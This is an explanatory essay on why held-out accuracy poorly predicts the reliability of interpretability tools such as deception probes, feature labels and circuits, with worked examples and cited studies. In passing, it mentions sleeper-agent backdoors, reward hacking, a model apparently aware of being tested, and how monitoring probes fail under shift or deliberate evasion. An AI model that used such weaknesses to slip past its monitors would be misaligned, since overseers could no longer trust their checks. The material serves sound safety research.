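# Why held-out accuracy is weak evidence that an interpretability tool is reliable

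## Three kinds of interpretability tool and how they are scored

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a neural network. Developers "specify how models learn, but not what they learn" (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside*). Training a language model adjusts billions of numbers until its outputs are good, but it doesn't produce an explanation of what those numbers do.

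Some interpretability tools flag a property such as deception, some attach a written description to a part of the network, and some pick out the few components that carry out a task. Researchers usually check these tools by measuring held-out accuracy, which is the share of correct answers on examples that they kept out of training but drew from the same source as the training examples. Several scores that are not strictly accuracies work the same way and can go under the same name.

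By late 2026 these tools are part of live safety systems. Google runs probes, the simplest kind of tool, in the public versions of its Gemini models to catch people who want help with cyberattacks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiments behind them. The best probes performed about as well as a second language model acting as monitor, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost, because Gemini already computes the internal numbers they use and the only extra expense is the probe itself. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists activation probes as the first layer of its internal monitoring for unwanted model behaviour.

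Anthropic's interpretability team spent years on a long-term plan to understand neural networks completely. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that the team now gives more weight to work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it out, so people who monitor only the written reasoning may catch less. Google DeepMind's team had already made a similar change, described in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith et al., December 2025).

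### Activations and layers

A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a list of numbers, thousands of them in a large model, and passes the list through a stack of layers. Each layer adds something to these numbers. One part of the layer, called attention, brings in information from other positions in the text. Another part, a small network called an MLP (multi-layer perceptron), transforms the list at each position separately. After any layer, the list is the sum of its starting numbers and everything added so far.

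An activation is the list of numbers that a network computes at one layer and one position while processing an input. A model with 30 layers produces 30,000 of them for a prompt of 1,000 tokens, and they mean nothing to a human reader. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained a pair of models to turn activations into ordinary sentences, in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. Anthropic used the method to audit its model Claude Opus 4.6 before release. The auditors found cases in which the model's activations suggested that it believed it was being tested, although its output never mentioned a test. Most tools extract only one fact at a time.

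### Probes

A probe is a small classifier trained to read a property, such as deception, from a model's activations. The linear probe is the standard version. It multiplies each number in the activation x by a weight, adds up the results and adds a constant:

score = w·x + b

If the score is above a chosen threshold, the probe flags the input. Suppose an activation had only three numbers, (1.2, −0.4, 0.7), and the probe had weights (2, 1, −1) and constant −0.5. The score would be 2.4 − 0.4 − 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.8, and with a threshold of zero the probe would flag the input. Many builders also map the score to the range from 0 to 1, which turns 0.8 into about 0.69 and the threshold of zero into 0.5. A prompt has many tokens, each with its own activation, and the simplest probe that Kramár and colleagues tried averages the scores over all the tokens.

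The weights come from labelled examples. A builder collects activations from, say, honest and deceptive answers and adjusts w and b until the scores separate the two groups. A quicker method is to average the activations in each group and use the difference between the averages as w.

Accuracy is the most familiar way to score the result, but it lumps together two different mistakes. Here are ten invented answers, five deceptive and five honest, in order of their probe score:

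| Probe score | Truth | Flagged at threshold 0.5 | Flagged at threshold 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.96 | deceptive | yes | yes |
| 0.91 | deceptive | yes | yes |
| 0.83 | honest | yes | yes |
| 0.74 | deceptive | yes | yes |
| 0.66 | deceptive | yes | no |
| 0.52 | honest | yes | no |
| 0.41 | deceptive | no | no |
| 0.30 | honest | no | no |
| 0.17 | honest | no | no |
| 0.08 | honest | no | no |

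The true positive rate is the share of real cases that a detector flags, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags by mistake. With the threshold at 0.5, this probe flags four of the five deceptive answers (a true positive rate of 80%) and two of the five honest ones (a false positive rate of 40%). At a threshold of 0.7, the rates fall to 60% and 20%. Accuracy is 70% at both thresholds, but the difference would matter to a company that had to act on the flags. Some papers, including Kramár and colleagues', instead report the false negative rate, which is the share of real cases missed. For this probe, it is 20% at the lower threshold and 40% at the higher.

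AUROC does not depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a detector scores a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The five deceptive and five honest answers in the table form 25 pairs. The two highest-scoring deceptive answers score above all five honest ones, the next two score above four each, and the last scores above three. The deceptive answer therefore scores higher in 21 of the 25 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.84.

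Barez and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment in which MacDiarmid and co-workers tested a probe on a "sleeper agent", a model deliberately made to behave normally until a trigger in the prompt, such as a particular year, set off a hidden harmful policy. The researchers needed no examples of the trigger or of the harm to build the probe. They followed the question "Are you doing something dangerous?" with "yes" in some prompts and "no" in others, and used the difference between the average activations as the probe. It distinguished triggered from ordinary inputs with an AUROC above 0.99. The researchers explained that the activations for triggered and ordinary inputs lay so far apart that many other directions would have separated them too.

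### Features and their labels

The builder of a probe decides in advance what to look for. Other researchers start from the network and look for the units of meaning it contains. Barez and colleagues note that one neuron often responds to several concepts that seem unrelated to people. Researchers have therefore turned from single neurons to directions in the space of activations, which are weighted combinations of many activations. A feature is a direction or unit inside a network that researchers take to stand for one concept.

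Sparse autoencoders are a common way to find many features at once. They are networks trained to approximate each activation x as a weighted sum of features from a large dictionary, x ≈ α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + …, where each φ is the direction of one feature and each α is its strength on that input. Training pushes nearly all the α's to zero, so only a few features account for any one activation.

The features in the dictionary have no names. Someone has to write a feature label, a description of what makes the feature active, usually by collecting the passages on which the feature is strongest and describing what they share. *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, gives a small example. Reward hacking is the use of a shortcut that satisfies the measure of success without doing the task. The paper finds a direction that accompanies reward hacking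 by comparing average activations on simple synthetic pieces of code, then looks for the internet text that activates the direction most. One passage was about manufacturers who design computers to be fast only during a speed test. Another was about an image-processing program that hid information it would need later in a nearly imperceptible signal. "Gaming a test or metric" would be a fair label. Neither passage much resembles the original code, which is some evidence that the direction stands for more than a quirk of those examples.

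To score a label, researchers give it to a person or a language model with some new passages and ask them to guess how active the feature is on each. Someone who knows only the label "gaming a test or metric" should guess high for a paragraph about a school that drills its pupils on last year's exam paper, and low for a soup recipe. The score is the agreement between the predicted and real activations, often measured as a correlation, which is near 1 if they rise and fall together and near 0 if they are unrelated. Barez and colleagues propose a similar measure for explanations in general, which is the rate at which people correctly predict a model's behaviour on held-out inputs with the explanation, minus the rate without it.

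### Interventions and circuits

Probes and labels come from watching a network run. To learn what an activation does, researchers have to make a causal intervention: they change the activation partway through a run and see how the output changes. Ablation removes the contribution of a component or direction, or replaces it with a neutral value such as zero or its average. Activation patching copies an activation from one run of the model into another run. Steering adds a direction to the activations to push behaviour one way. Barez and colleagues cite a single direction that moves a language model towards or away from refusing requests.

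Interventions are the main evidence for circuits. A circuit is a subset of a network's components said to carry out a given behaviour. In the textbook example, a language model given the sequence A B C A B tends to continue with C, because C followed B earlier. In a small model with two layers and no MLPs, two attention heads are enough to do this (a head is one of several units that work in parallel within a layer's attention). The first-layer head copies information about each token to the next position, so the position of C also carries information about B. At the final B, the second-layer head uses that information to attend to the position of C and raises the probability of C.

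Patching can test this explanation. We also run the model on A B D A B, then copy the activation at D's position after the first layer into the same position in the original run. If the explanation is right, the prediction should change from C to D.

To score a circuit, researchers define the task as a set of prompts that call for the behaviour. They then ablate everything outside the proposed circuit and measure faithfulness, the degree to which the circuit still reproduces the full model's behaviour. They normally report an average over the prompts. Unlike the scores for probes and labels, this score involves intervening on the model. However, the prompts tend to come from one source, as do the test examples for a probe.

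### Data splits and the i.i.d. assumption

Builders of any such tool divide their data into three splits. They fit the tool on the training split and use the validation split to make their remaining choices, such as which layer to use, which design to keep and where to set the threshold. They use the test split only to measure the finished tool.

The last separation matters because the best of many probes tends to score higher on the examples used to choose it than on new ones. If a hundred probes guess at random on the same 100 examples, half of them positive, the best will typically get about 62 right. On 100 new examples, it will get about 50 right. Kramár and colleagues followed good practice by keeping the three splits free of shared prompts and setting their thresholds on validation data. They went further by making every test set differ in kind from the training data.

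In ordinary held-out testing, by contrast, the builder gathers one pool of examples, shuffles it and splits it into training and test sets. The statistics then rest on the assumption that the examples are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that each is drawn separately from the same unchanging source.

Under that assumption, we can calculate a test score's margin of error. Suppose a probe gets 950 of 1,000 fresh examples right. The standard error of an accuracy p measured on n examples is √(p(1 − p)/n), which here is √(0.95 × 0.05/1,000), or about 0.7 percentage points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, so it is 95% plus or minus about 1.4 points. If many teams each drew their own 1,000 examples and calculated this interval, about 95% of the intervals would contain the probe's true accuracy on the source.

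Both halves of the assumption can fail. Independence fails when the examples are near-copies. Suppose the thousand examples were 50 templates with the names swapped, and the probe got either all or none of each template's examples right. The builder would then have only 50 independent draws, and the margin of error would be about 6 points instead of 1.4. A careful builder can spot this by looking at the data and correct for it.

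More test data from the same source will not help if the tool is used on inputs from a different one. A million fresh examples would shrink the margin of error to about 0.04 percentage points, but only for the probe's accuracy on the source sampled. If that source was a set of short invented dialogues, the result would be consistent with either 94% or 60% accuracy on a software agent's long working transcripts.

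## The argument from a high held-out score to a trustworthy tool

A company that deploys a probe because it scored 95% on held-out examples is relying on an argument, usually without writing it down. The score supports the decision only if several other things are true:

1. The test inputs resemble the ones that the tool will meet in use.
2. The labels in the test data record the property that the company cares about.
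3. The average over test examples reflects the cost of the tool's errors.
4. The tool reads information that the model itself uses.
5. Neither the model nor its users change their behaviour in response to the tool.

The argument from a held-out score depends on these premises, and the test checks none of them. How many of them matter depends on the claim. A monitor that flags transcripts for human review doesn't need premise 4, because if deception leaves a reliable by-product in the activations, the monitor can detect it whether or not the model uses it. The monitor does need the other four. Premise 5 is awkward because it can stop being true within a month of the test.

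If a feature label is only meant to predict when the feature will be active, the measured activations serve as the correct answers, so premise 2 holds almost automatically and most of the risk lies in premise 1. A further claim that the model uses the feature to decide whether to refuse a request also depends on premise 4. For a circuit explanation, premise 4 is most of the claim. Premise 1 determines how far the explanation extends beyond the tested prompts, and premise 3 matters because a good average can hide prompts on which the circuit fails.

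### Two probes with the same perfect score

Suppose only two numbers in an activation matter. One is +1 if an answer is deceptive and −1 if it is honest. The other is +3 if the model is playing a fictional character and −3 if it is not. Every deceptive example in the dataset comes from role-play and every honest one from ordinary chat, so the two numbers have the same sign in every example. Probe A scores answers by the deception number and probe B by the role-play number. Both flag any score above zero.

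| Answer | Activation | In the builder's data? | Probe A | Probe B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive, role-play | (1, 3) | yes | right | right |
| Honest, ordinary chat | (−1, −3) | yes | right | right |
| Honest, role-play | (−1, 3) | no | right | wrong |
| Deceptive, ordinary chat | (1, −3) | no | right | wrong |

Both probes score 100% on any held-out sample from the builder's data, however large. If all four kinds of answer are equally common in use, probe A still scores 100%, but probe B scores 50%, the same as random guessing.

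A standard method, taking the difference of averages, can produce the worse probe. The average deceptive activation in the builder's data is (1, 3) and the average honest one is (−1, −3), so the weights are (2, 6). A deceptive answer in ordinary chat scores 2 × 1 + 6 × (−3) = −16, so the probe misses it. This probe makes the same decision as probe B in all four rows. It tracks the confound, role-play, because role-play has the larger effect on the activations.

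Feature labels can have the same problem. In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) imagine a neuron that makes a translation model choose the masculine form in Spanish. In their toy training data, every doctor is male and every man is a doctor. "Refers to a doctor" and "refers to a man" therefore predict the neuron's activity equally well, but only the first label would mean that the model infers gender from profession. A researcher needs sentences about female doctors or men in other jobs to choose between the labels.

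Sometimes a predictor that relies on the wrong cue gets the higher held-out score. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) simulates a task with a shape cue, which gives the right answer about 85% of the time in any setting, and a colour cue, which matches the label in up to 98% of training examples. Ordinary training produced a predictor that relied on colour. Its accuracy approached 99% in training but fell to 14% when the colour cue reversed, while a shape-only predictor stayed near 85%. A builder who compared the two on held-out examples from the training source would have picked the colour predictor.

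### Underspecification

The held-out score gives no reason to prefer either probe A or probe B. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many predictors with equally good held-out scores. Some of these predictors may work well in other settings, but the procedure cannot distinguish them from the rest.

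In one example close to the toy case, D'Amour and colleagues studied linear models that predict medical traits such as eye pressure from genetic variants. Many variants occur together so often that swapping one for another barely changes a model's score. The researchers built 1,000 predictors that differed in which variant they used from each such cluster. All did about equally well on British test data, but their performance varied far more on people from other backgrounds. The rank correlation between the two sets of results was only 0.135, so the British score was very weak evidence of which predictors would transfer.

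Larger models behaved similarly. The researchers trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, changing only the random seed. Held-out accuracy averaged 75.9% across the copies, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated images, average accuracy fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. The held-out score did not reliably predict which copies would do better on these images. The size of the effect depended on how the images were changed, though. When the researchers altered brightness instead, the standard deviation was only 0.3 points.

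They also fine-tuned ten copies of a classifier that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. The copies' scores varied more on photographs from a camera type absent from the training data than on the standard test set.

Probes often have far more weights than training examples, which makes underspecification likely. In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Bajwa and Poesio (2026) trained deception probes on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, whose activations contain 4,096 numbers. They put each of 306 true facts after an instruction to be honest and again after an instruction to be deceptive, then held out a fifth of the facts, which left about 490 training texts. Many sets of weights can separate so few texts, and the choice among them depends on the fitting method. Bajwa and Poesio therefore base their conclusions on data from other sources.

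### What the held-out score leaves out

Learning theory gives a more exact account of the gap between test and use. In *A theory of learning from different domains*, Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009) prove a limit on how badly a classifier can do when the inputs change. Leaving out a correction for sample size, it is:

error in use ≤ source error + ½d + λ

The source error is the classifier's error rate on the kind of data its builder collected, and it is the only term that held-out testing estimates.

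The divergence d measures how much the change of inputs could matter to classifiers of a given type, such as all linear probes. Any two of these classifiers have one rate of disagreement on the source inputs and another on the inputs met in use. The divergence is twice the largest gap between these two rates across all pairs. Estimating it requires inputs from both settings, but no labels.

The last term, λ, is the lowest total error that a single classifier of this type can achieve on the two settings. It is large if no such classifier does well on both, which could happen if the training labels counted only outright lies, while the labels in the setting where the tool is used also counted misleading silence. Measuring λ requires labelled examples from that setting.

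We can calculate all three terms if we treat probes A and B as the only candidates. Both have a source error of zero. They never disagree on the builder's data but disagree on half of the inputs in use, so d is 1 and ½d is 0.5. Probe A makes no errors in either setting, so λ is zero. The theorem's upper limit on either probe's error in use is therefore 50%, although A is never wrong and B is wrong half the time.

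The limit is usually too loose to use in calculations. The full theorem's correction for a finite sample depends on how flexible the classifiers are. For linear probes with 4,096 weights and 100,000 unlabelled inputs from each setting, the correction alone is about 4, and an error rate cannot exceed 1. The theorem is still useful as a list of what a builder has to find out, but the list is incomplete because the theorem counts every mistake equally and assumes the labels are correct.

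### Accuracy on the line

The best case for held-out accuracy comes from experiments. A loose limit allows accuracy on new data to vary widely, but in practice that accuracy is often very predictable. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained more than 3,000 models and tested them on data from their training source and on shifted data. They converted each accuracy to the corresponding point on a normal curve, then plotted the results on shifted data against those on data from the training source. For many shifts, the models fell close to a straight line.

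R², the share of the variation in accuracy on the shifted data that the line accounts for, was 0.997 for 1,060 models trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, and tested on a newer collection made in a similar way. It was 0.984 for models tested on satellite images from later years and scored on their worst-performing region. Old and new types of model fell on the same line, and more training data moved a model along it.

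If this held for interpretability tools, a builder could choose the probe with the best held-out score and expect it to be the best in use, but it might still not be good enough. Miller and colleagues generally found lower accuracy on shifted data than on held-out data. In one of their simulations, where the line relating the two had a slope of 0.7, a held-out accuracy of 95% corresponds to about 88% on shifted data, and 99% to about 95%. A builder can't estimate the slope from held-out scores alone and needs at least some inputs from the new source.

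They also prove that such a line appears in a simple mathematical model if the shift is in a random direction, unrelated to the classifiers under test. The proof does not cover a shift in the cue that a classifier relies on, as happens to probe B, or a shift chosen by someone who knows the classifiers, such as a user trying to get past a monitor.

Miller and colleagues found exceptions to their own result. In Camelyon17, a set of tissue images for detecting breast cancer, the shifted data come from a hospital that is absent from training. Models with 95% held-out accuracy scored from about 50% to 95% on that hospital's images. *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (Teney and colleagues, 2022) reports that on Camelyon17 and four of five other datasets, models with better held-out scores sometimes did worse on shifted data, so choosing the model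 with the highest held-out score would be a mistake in those cases.

When some training labels are wrong, models with higher held-out accuracy can be less accurate on shifted data. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) trained over 400 models on satellite images in which the region was a confound, and corrupted the labels at a rate of 0.5. Among models that fitted every training label, including the wrong ones, higher held-out accuracy went with lower accuracy on shifted data. The relationship stayed positive when the labels were clean or when the models did not fit them perfectly. In a simpler linear setting with noisy labels, adding data raised held-out accuracy but lowered accuracy on shifted data.

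An average over a whole test set can also hide a reversal. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) examined 71,433 chest X-rays from a hospital system that the models had not trained on. The correlation between the models' held-out accuracy and their accuracy on these X-rays was 0.86 over the full set but −0.60 on a subset of 55,000. The negative result calls for some caution because an algorithm had searched for a subset with this property, but the researchers checked it on models not used in the search. The correlation stayed positive on random subsets.

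Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that so many benchmarks show the line because most of them never break the confound. They derive conditions under which a shift can reveal that a model depends on a confound, and show that the line disappears when those conditions hold. A defender of held-out accuracy can answer that many of these benchmarks use real cameras and satellites, so mild shifts may be what most users will meet. That answer is reasonable for wildlife photographs, but much less reassuring for a deception probe whose training examples all came from a model instructed to deceive.

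The direct evidence on probes is less favourable than the evidence on image classifiers. In *From Signals to Transfer*, Srey, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared 19 kinds of internal signal for predicting whether a language model's answer is correct. Raw activations and attention patterns were hard to beat on data from the training source, but lost much of their lead on other datasets. More complex probes improved some of the weaker signals on data from the training source, but generally did worse than linear probes after a shift. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) compared probes with a baseline that needs no training, the probability the model assigned to its own answer. It reports that, with one exception, none of its probes outperformed this baseline on any shifted data.

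*Latent Undertow* (2026) trains probes to recognise malicious inputs, using 29 datasets. In ordinary cross-validation, which repeats the held-out test on different splits of the pooled data, accuracy had a standard deviation of about 0.01. When the test set was a whole dataset left out of training, the standard deviation was between 0.25 and 0.30. Some of this spread may come from the fixed threshold, because 22 of the datasets contain only malicious or only harmless inputs. Even so, a margin of error based on the ordinary splits would have been far too narrow for accuracy on a new dataset.

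Researchers have found better predictors of shifted performance, but these use data from the new setting. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (Baek et al., 2022) compared how often pairs of models agree on familiar inputs and on shifted ones. Agreement followed a line exactly when accuracy did, and on Camelyon17 neither did. When both followed a line, the two lines had the same slope and position. A builder can therefore check for the line, and estimate its slope, without labels from the new source. The check is less dependable when there is a confound, because agreement then departs from accuracy, as *Accuracy on the Curve* (2023) finds. For example, several copies of probe B would agree perfectly while getting half of the answers wrong.

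*Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity* (Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte, 2026) measures how closely a probe's direction matches that of a second probe trained on data from a new source, giving more weight to directions in which those data vary more. This similarity predicted the first probe's AUROC on the new data with an R² of at least 0.93 in every condition. But computing it requires labelled examples from the new source, and anyone who has those can test the first probe on them directly.

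### Observation, intervention and the choice of inputs

Besides testing on other inputs, a researcher can intervene on the model. These are separate choices, so there are four kinds of test.

| | Inputs from the original source | Shifted inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | Held-out accuracy of a probe; agreement between a feature label and activations on similar text | The same scores on another dataset, or on counterfactual inputs |
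| Intervention | Faithfulness of a circuit, or the effect of steering, on prompts like those used to find it | The same ablation, patching or steering on prompts of another kind |

Counterfactual inputs belong in the right-hand column because they supply combinations missing from the original data, such as an honest answer in role-play. Moving down a row addresses premise 4, and moving right addresses premise 1.

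Success in one row does not guarantee success in the other. Bajwa and Poesio used each of their main probe directions both to detect a behaviour and to steer the model towards it. Logistic regression, which fits weights to separate the two groups, gave better detectors for deception and awareness of high stakes, but the difference of averages gave better steering directions for both. The pattern reversed for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's false belief.

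Interventions have an advantage even on the original inputs. A researcher can change the role-play number in an activation and leave the deception number alone, creating a combination missing from the builder's data. If the model's output stays the same, the model was not using the role-play number on those prompts, though it may use it on others. Similarly, a circuit found on short prompts may leave out a component that takes over on long ones, and no ablation on short prompts will reveal this. Lee and colleagues give the example of a feature that seems to link gender with profession in data where the two go together. Intervening on it might reduce a model's bias on that data but fail on text where gender and profession don't go together, because the feature may do something different there.

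## Information a model contains and information it uses

A property is decodable if a probe can recover it from a model's activations on new examples. The model uses the property if changing the part of the activations that carries it would change the model's output. Held-out accuracy measures decodability, so the fourth premise above, that the model uses what the probe reads, needs separate evidence.

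Suppose a model classifies product reviews as favourable or unfavourable. The first number in its activation is +1 for a favourable review and −1 for an unfavourable one. The second is +1 for a long review and −1 for a short one. The model computes its output as 3 × (first number) + 0 × (second number) and answers "favourable" if the result is positive. A probe that reads the second number separates long reviews from short ones with 100% accuracy. A long, favourable review has the activation (1, 1) and an output of 3. Changing the second number to −1 leaves the output at 3, because the model doesn't use the review's length even though its activation contains it.

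Real networks can easily contain information they don't use. Since each layer adds to the activation, facts about the input can pass through many layers that don't use them. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026) draws the same distinction between containing and using information for models that control robots. A probe may read the height of a red mug from the activations, but the model uses that signal only if editing the activations to encode a greater height makes the robot act as if the mug were higher.

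### Control tasks and selectivity

A high score may also owe more to the probe than to the model. Activations usually identify the word at their position, so a flexible probe with enough training data can memorise a label for each word. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a way to measure this. They probed ELMo, an early language model, for parts of speech, using a standard set of 45 tags. Their control task works as follows:

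1. For each distinct word in the vocabulary, draw one of the 45 tags at random, with the same frequencies as the real tags.
2. Give every occurrence of the word that tag, whatever the context. If "dog" draws "adverb", it is an adverb in every sentence.
3. Train the same kind of probe on the same activations to predict the random tags.
4. Subtract its accuracy from the accuracy on the real tags. The difference is the probe's selectivity.

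ELMo cannot have learned the random tags, because they have no basis in English. The probe can only succeed by recognising each word and memorising its tag.

A linear probe scored 97.2% on real parts of speech and 71.2% on the control task, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. Anyone choosing by held-out accuracy would have picked the second probe, although it could also memorise nearly all the control task's nonsense labels. Cutting its hidden layer to 10 units lowered accuracy by 0.1 points and raised selectivity to 16.6. Dropout, a popular way to restrain probes by switching off random units during training, did not improve selectivity.

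Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their order. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to extract from the first layer, so the probe relies on it more there. The probe reached 96.3% accuracy, with a selectivity of 20.6, even on an untrained network placed on top of ELMo's word representations.

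*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions Hewitt and Liang's assumption that the probe alone is responsible for success on random labels. It argues that the activations may already contain what the control task requires, and reports a case in which selectivity ranked the probes in the opposite order to the paper's other evidence. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) replaces accuracy with the amount of information needed to transmit both the probe and the labels it predicts. A probe that memorises thousands of arbitrary pairs takes a lot of information to describe, so this measure penalises it without a separate control task.

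Deception is not a property of single words, so a builder testing a deception probe could assign random labels to scenarios instead of words. The builder would train the probe on those labels and test it on new wordings of the same scenarios. A high score would suggest that the probe can recognise scenarios and might be doing so on the real task.

### Properties that a task does not need

Even a selective probe may find information that the model does not use. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) probed for a property that they had made useless for the model's task. They trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. For one set of networks, they kept only training pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense. Tense was the same in every training example, so it could not help with the task.

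A probe could still tell past from present. For one network design, it scored 82.8% after the past-tense training and 82.9% after training on the same number of unfiltered pairs. Guessing would score 50%. The results for singular and plural subjects and objects were similar. The probe could not have got these scores by memorising words, because the words that carried the property in its test data did not occur in its training data.

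Much of the information came from the word representations the networks started with, which had already been trained on other text. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random numbers instead, the two scores for tense fell to 63.1% and 63.8%, still above chance and still about equal.

The effect was starker in an artificial task, in which a network was given two strings of letters and trained to tell whether they began with the same letter, a or b. The researchers inserted a c at a random position in a random half of the strings. The c had no connection with the answer, but a probe on the network still detected it well above chance. Probes did worse on networks with smaller internal representations, which apparently had less room for irrelevant detail. If that pattern holds for language models, whose activations contain thousands of numbers, we should expect probes to find much information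 that the models never use.

### Amnesic probing

To test for use, a researcher can remove a property and see whether the model gets worse. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, did this with BERT, a language model that predicts words from the text on both sides. Their method starts with an ordinary linear probe. If ŵ is the probe's weight vector, scaled to length one, they replace each activation x with

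x′ = x − (x·ŵ)ŵ

This operation, called projecting out, leaves the vector with no component along the probe's direction. In the review example, the length probe has ŵ = (0, 1), so (1, 1) becomes (1, 0) and the output remains 3.

One round is rarely enough, because a new probe can often find the property in another direction. Elazar and colleagues therefore trained another probe on the altered activations, projected out its directions, and repeated this until a new probe was barely more accurate than always guessing the most common label. They then measured how well BERT predicted words from the altered activations. Since removing any directions might worsen the predictions, they also removed an equal number of random directions for comparison.

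They did this for six grammatical properties. In the version below, BERT's input included the word it had to predict, so its accuracy before any removal was about 94%. All figures except the number of directions are percentages.

| Property removed | Probe accuracy before removal | Directions removed | Word prediction after removal | After removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation to other words | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
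| Part of speech, 45 tags | 89.5 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of named entity | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

Elazar and colleagues found no correlation between how accurately probes detected six linguistic properties and how important those properties were for the model's task (p = 0.871). Probes detected the start of a phrase with 85.1% accuracy, but removing that information did not hurt the model's performance. Performance fell most when they removed information about grammatical relations, the property with the lowest probe accuracy.

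That headline result is weaker than it looks because, with only six properties, a rank correlation has to reach almost 0.9 to be statistically significant, so the test would have missed a moderate relationship. The number of directions removed also varied greatly between properties. BERT's activations contain only 768 numbers, so removing 738 directions, even overlapping ones, destroys most of the information in them. Elazar and colleagues warn against ranking the properties by importance for this reason. The phrase-boundary result is better evidence because it shows directly that a property can be easy to decode but unnecessary at the point where the researchers removed it.

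That finding applies to only one point in the network, because the table covers removals made just before BERT's final prediction. When the researchers hid the target word and removed phrase information from the middle layers instead, word prediction got somewhat worse. BERT may use phrase boundaries early on and then retain the information without using it.

### Why erasure can mislead

Amnesic probing depends on removing one property completely and leaving everything else unchanged, but Elazar and colleagues could only remove information that a linear probe can read. When they erased part-of-speech information (12 tags) from any of BERT's first seven layers, with the target word visible, later layers recovered most of it, and probe accuracy there ended up only 6 to 13 points below normal.

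Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, measured both requirements with separate probes trained on other data. They used sentences such as "the boy with the keys locks the door", in which the verb has to agree with "boy" and not "keys". On a scale from 0 to 1, the erasure method that Elazar and colleagues used scored 0.33 for completeness, or how fully it removed the subject's grammatical number, and 0.78 for leaving the other noun's number alone. A different method, which used the same trained classifiers to push the activation from singular to plural or the reverse, scored 1.00 for completeness and 0.72 for leaving the other noun's number alone.

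Canby and colleagues conclude that replacing a property's value is more reliable than erasing it. They acknowledge that part of the gap may come from how they measured it. Every English noun is singular or plural, so the probes used for measurement were never trained on anything like an activation with that property erased. They also found that no method was reliable at every layer of BERT. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) has since reported perfect completeness for a newer method on grammatical tests with Llama-3-8B, a larger language model.

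Removal can also fail by removing too much. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, prove that a probe can put weight on a correlated feature even when the target feature alone would give perfect accuracy. Their proof concerns probes that maximise the margin, the distance between the dividing line and the nearest examples. If the correlated feature also separates those nearest examples correctly, giving it some weight widens the margin, so training produces a probe that uses both features.

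Projecting out a probe's direction can make an unused property look important if the probe also picks up a property the model uses. Suppose a classifier decides only by the sign of a profession score and ignores a gender score. Two people both have a profession score of 1, but their gender scores are 3 and −3. If the gender probe has learned equal weights on both scores, projecting out its direction turns (1, 3) into (−1, 1) and (1, −3) into (2, −2). The classifier now puts the two people in different professions because their gender scores differ. Its accuracy falls, and a researcher doing amnesic probing would wrongly infer that the original classifier relied on gender.

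In *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) repeated three of the BERT experiments and found that such damage can be large enough to hide the effect being measured. The original erasure method needed more rounds than it had in the original experiments. For the 45-tag parts of speech, it reduced word prediction accuracy to 14.6%, but removing the same number of random directions reduced it to 4.9%. By the method's own rule, the experiment gave no evidence that BERT used the property.

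Two gentler methods gave clearer results. Mean projection removes one direction per tag, found by comparing the average activation for that tag with the average for all others. It lowered accuracy to 65.4%, while removing random directions left it at 93.9%. LEACE, which provably removes all the information about a property that a linear probe could use, lowered accuracy to 71.0%. BERT therefore seems to use parts of speech, but the loss is 23 to 29 points, not the 82 that Elazar and colleagues first reported. These figures come from single runs, although Dobrzeniecka and colleagues say that repeated runs gave similar results.

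A removal that has no effect is also hard to interpret, because a model can hold the same information twice. Suppose a model answers "yes" if either of two numbers is positive, and both are +1. Setting either one to zero doesn't change the answer, even though the model uses both. The answer changes only if both are set to zero. *Refit the Probe* (2026) makes the general point in its subtitle, "Single-Direction Ablation Is Not a Necessity Test".

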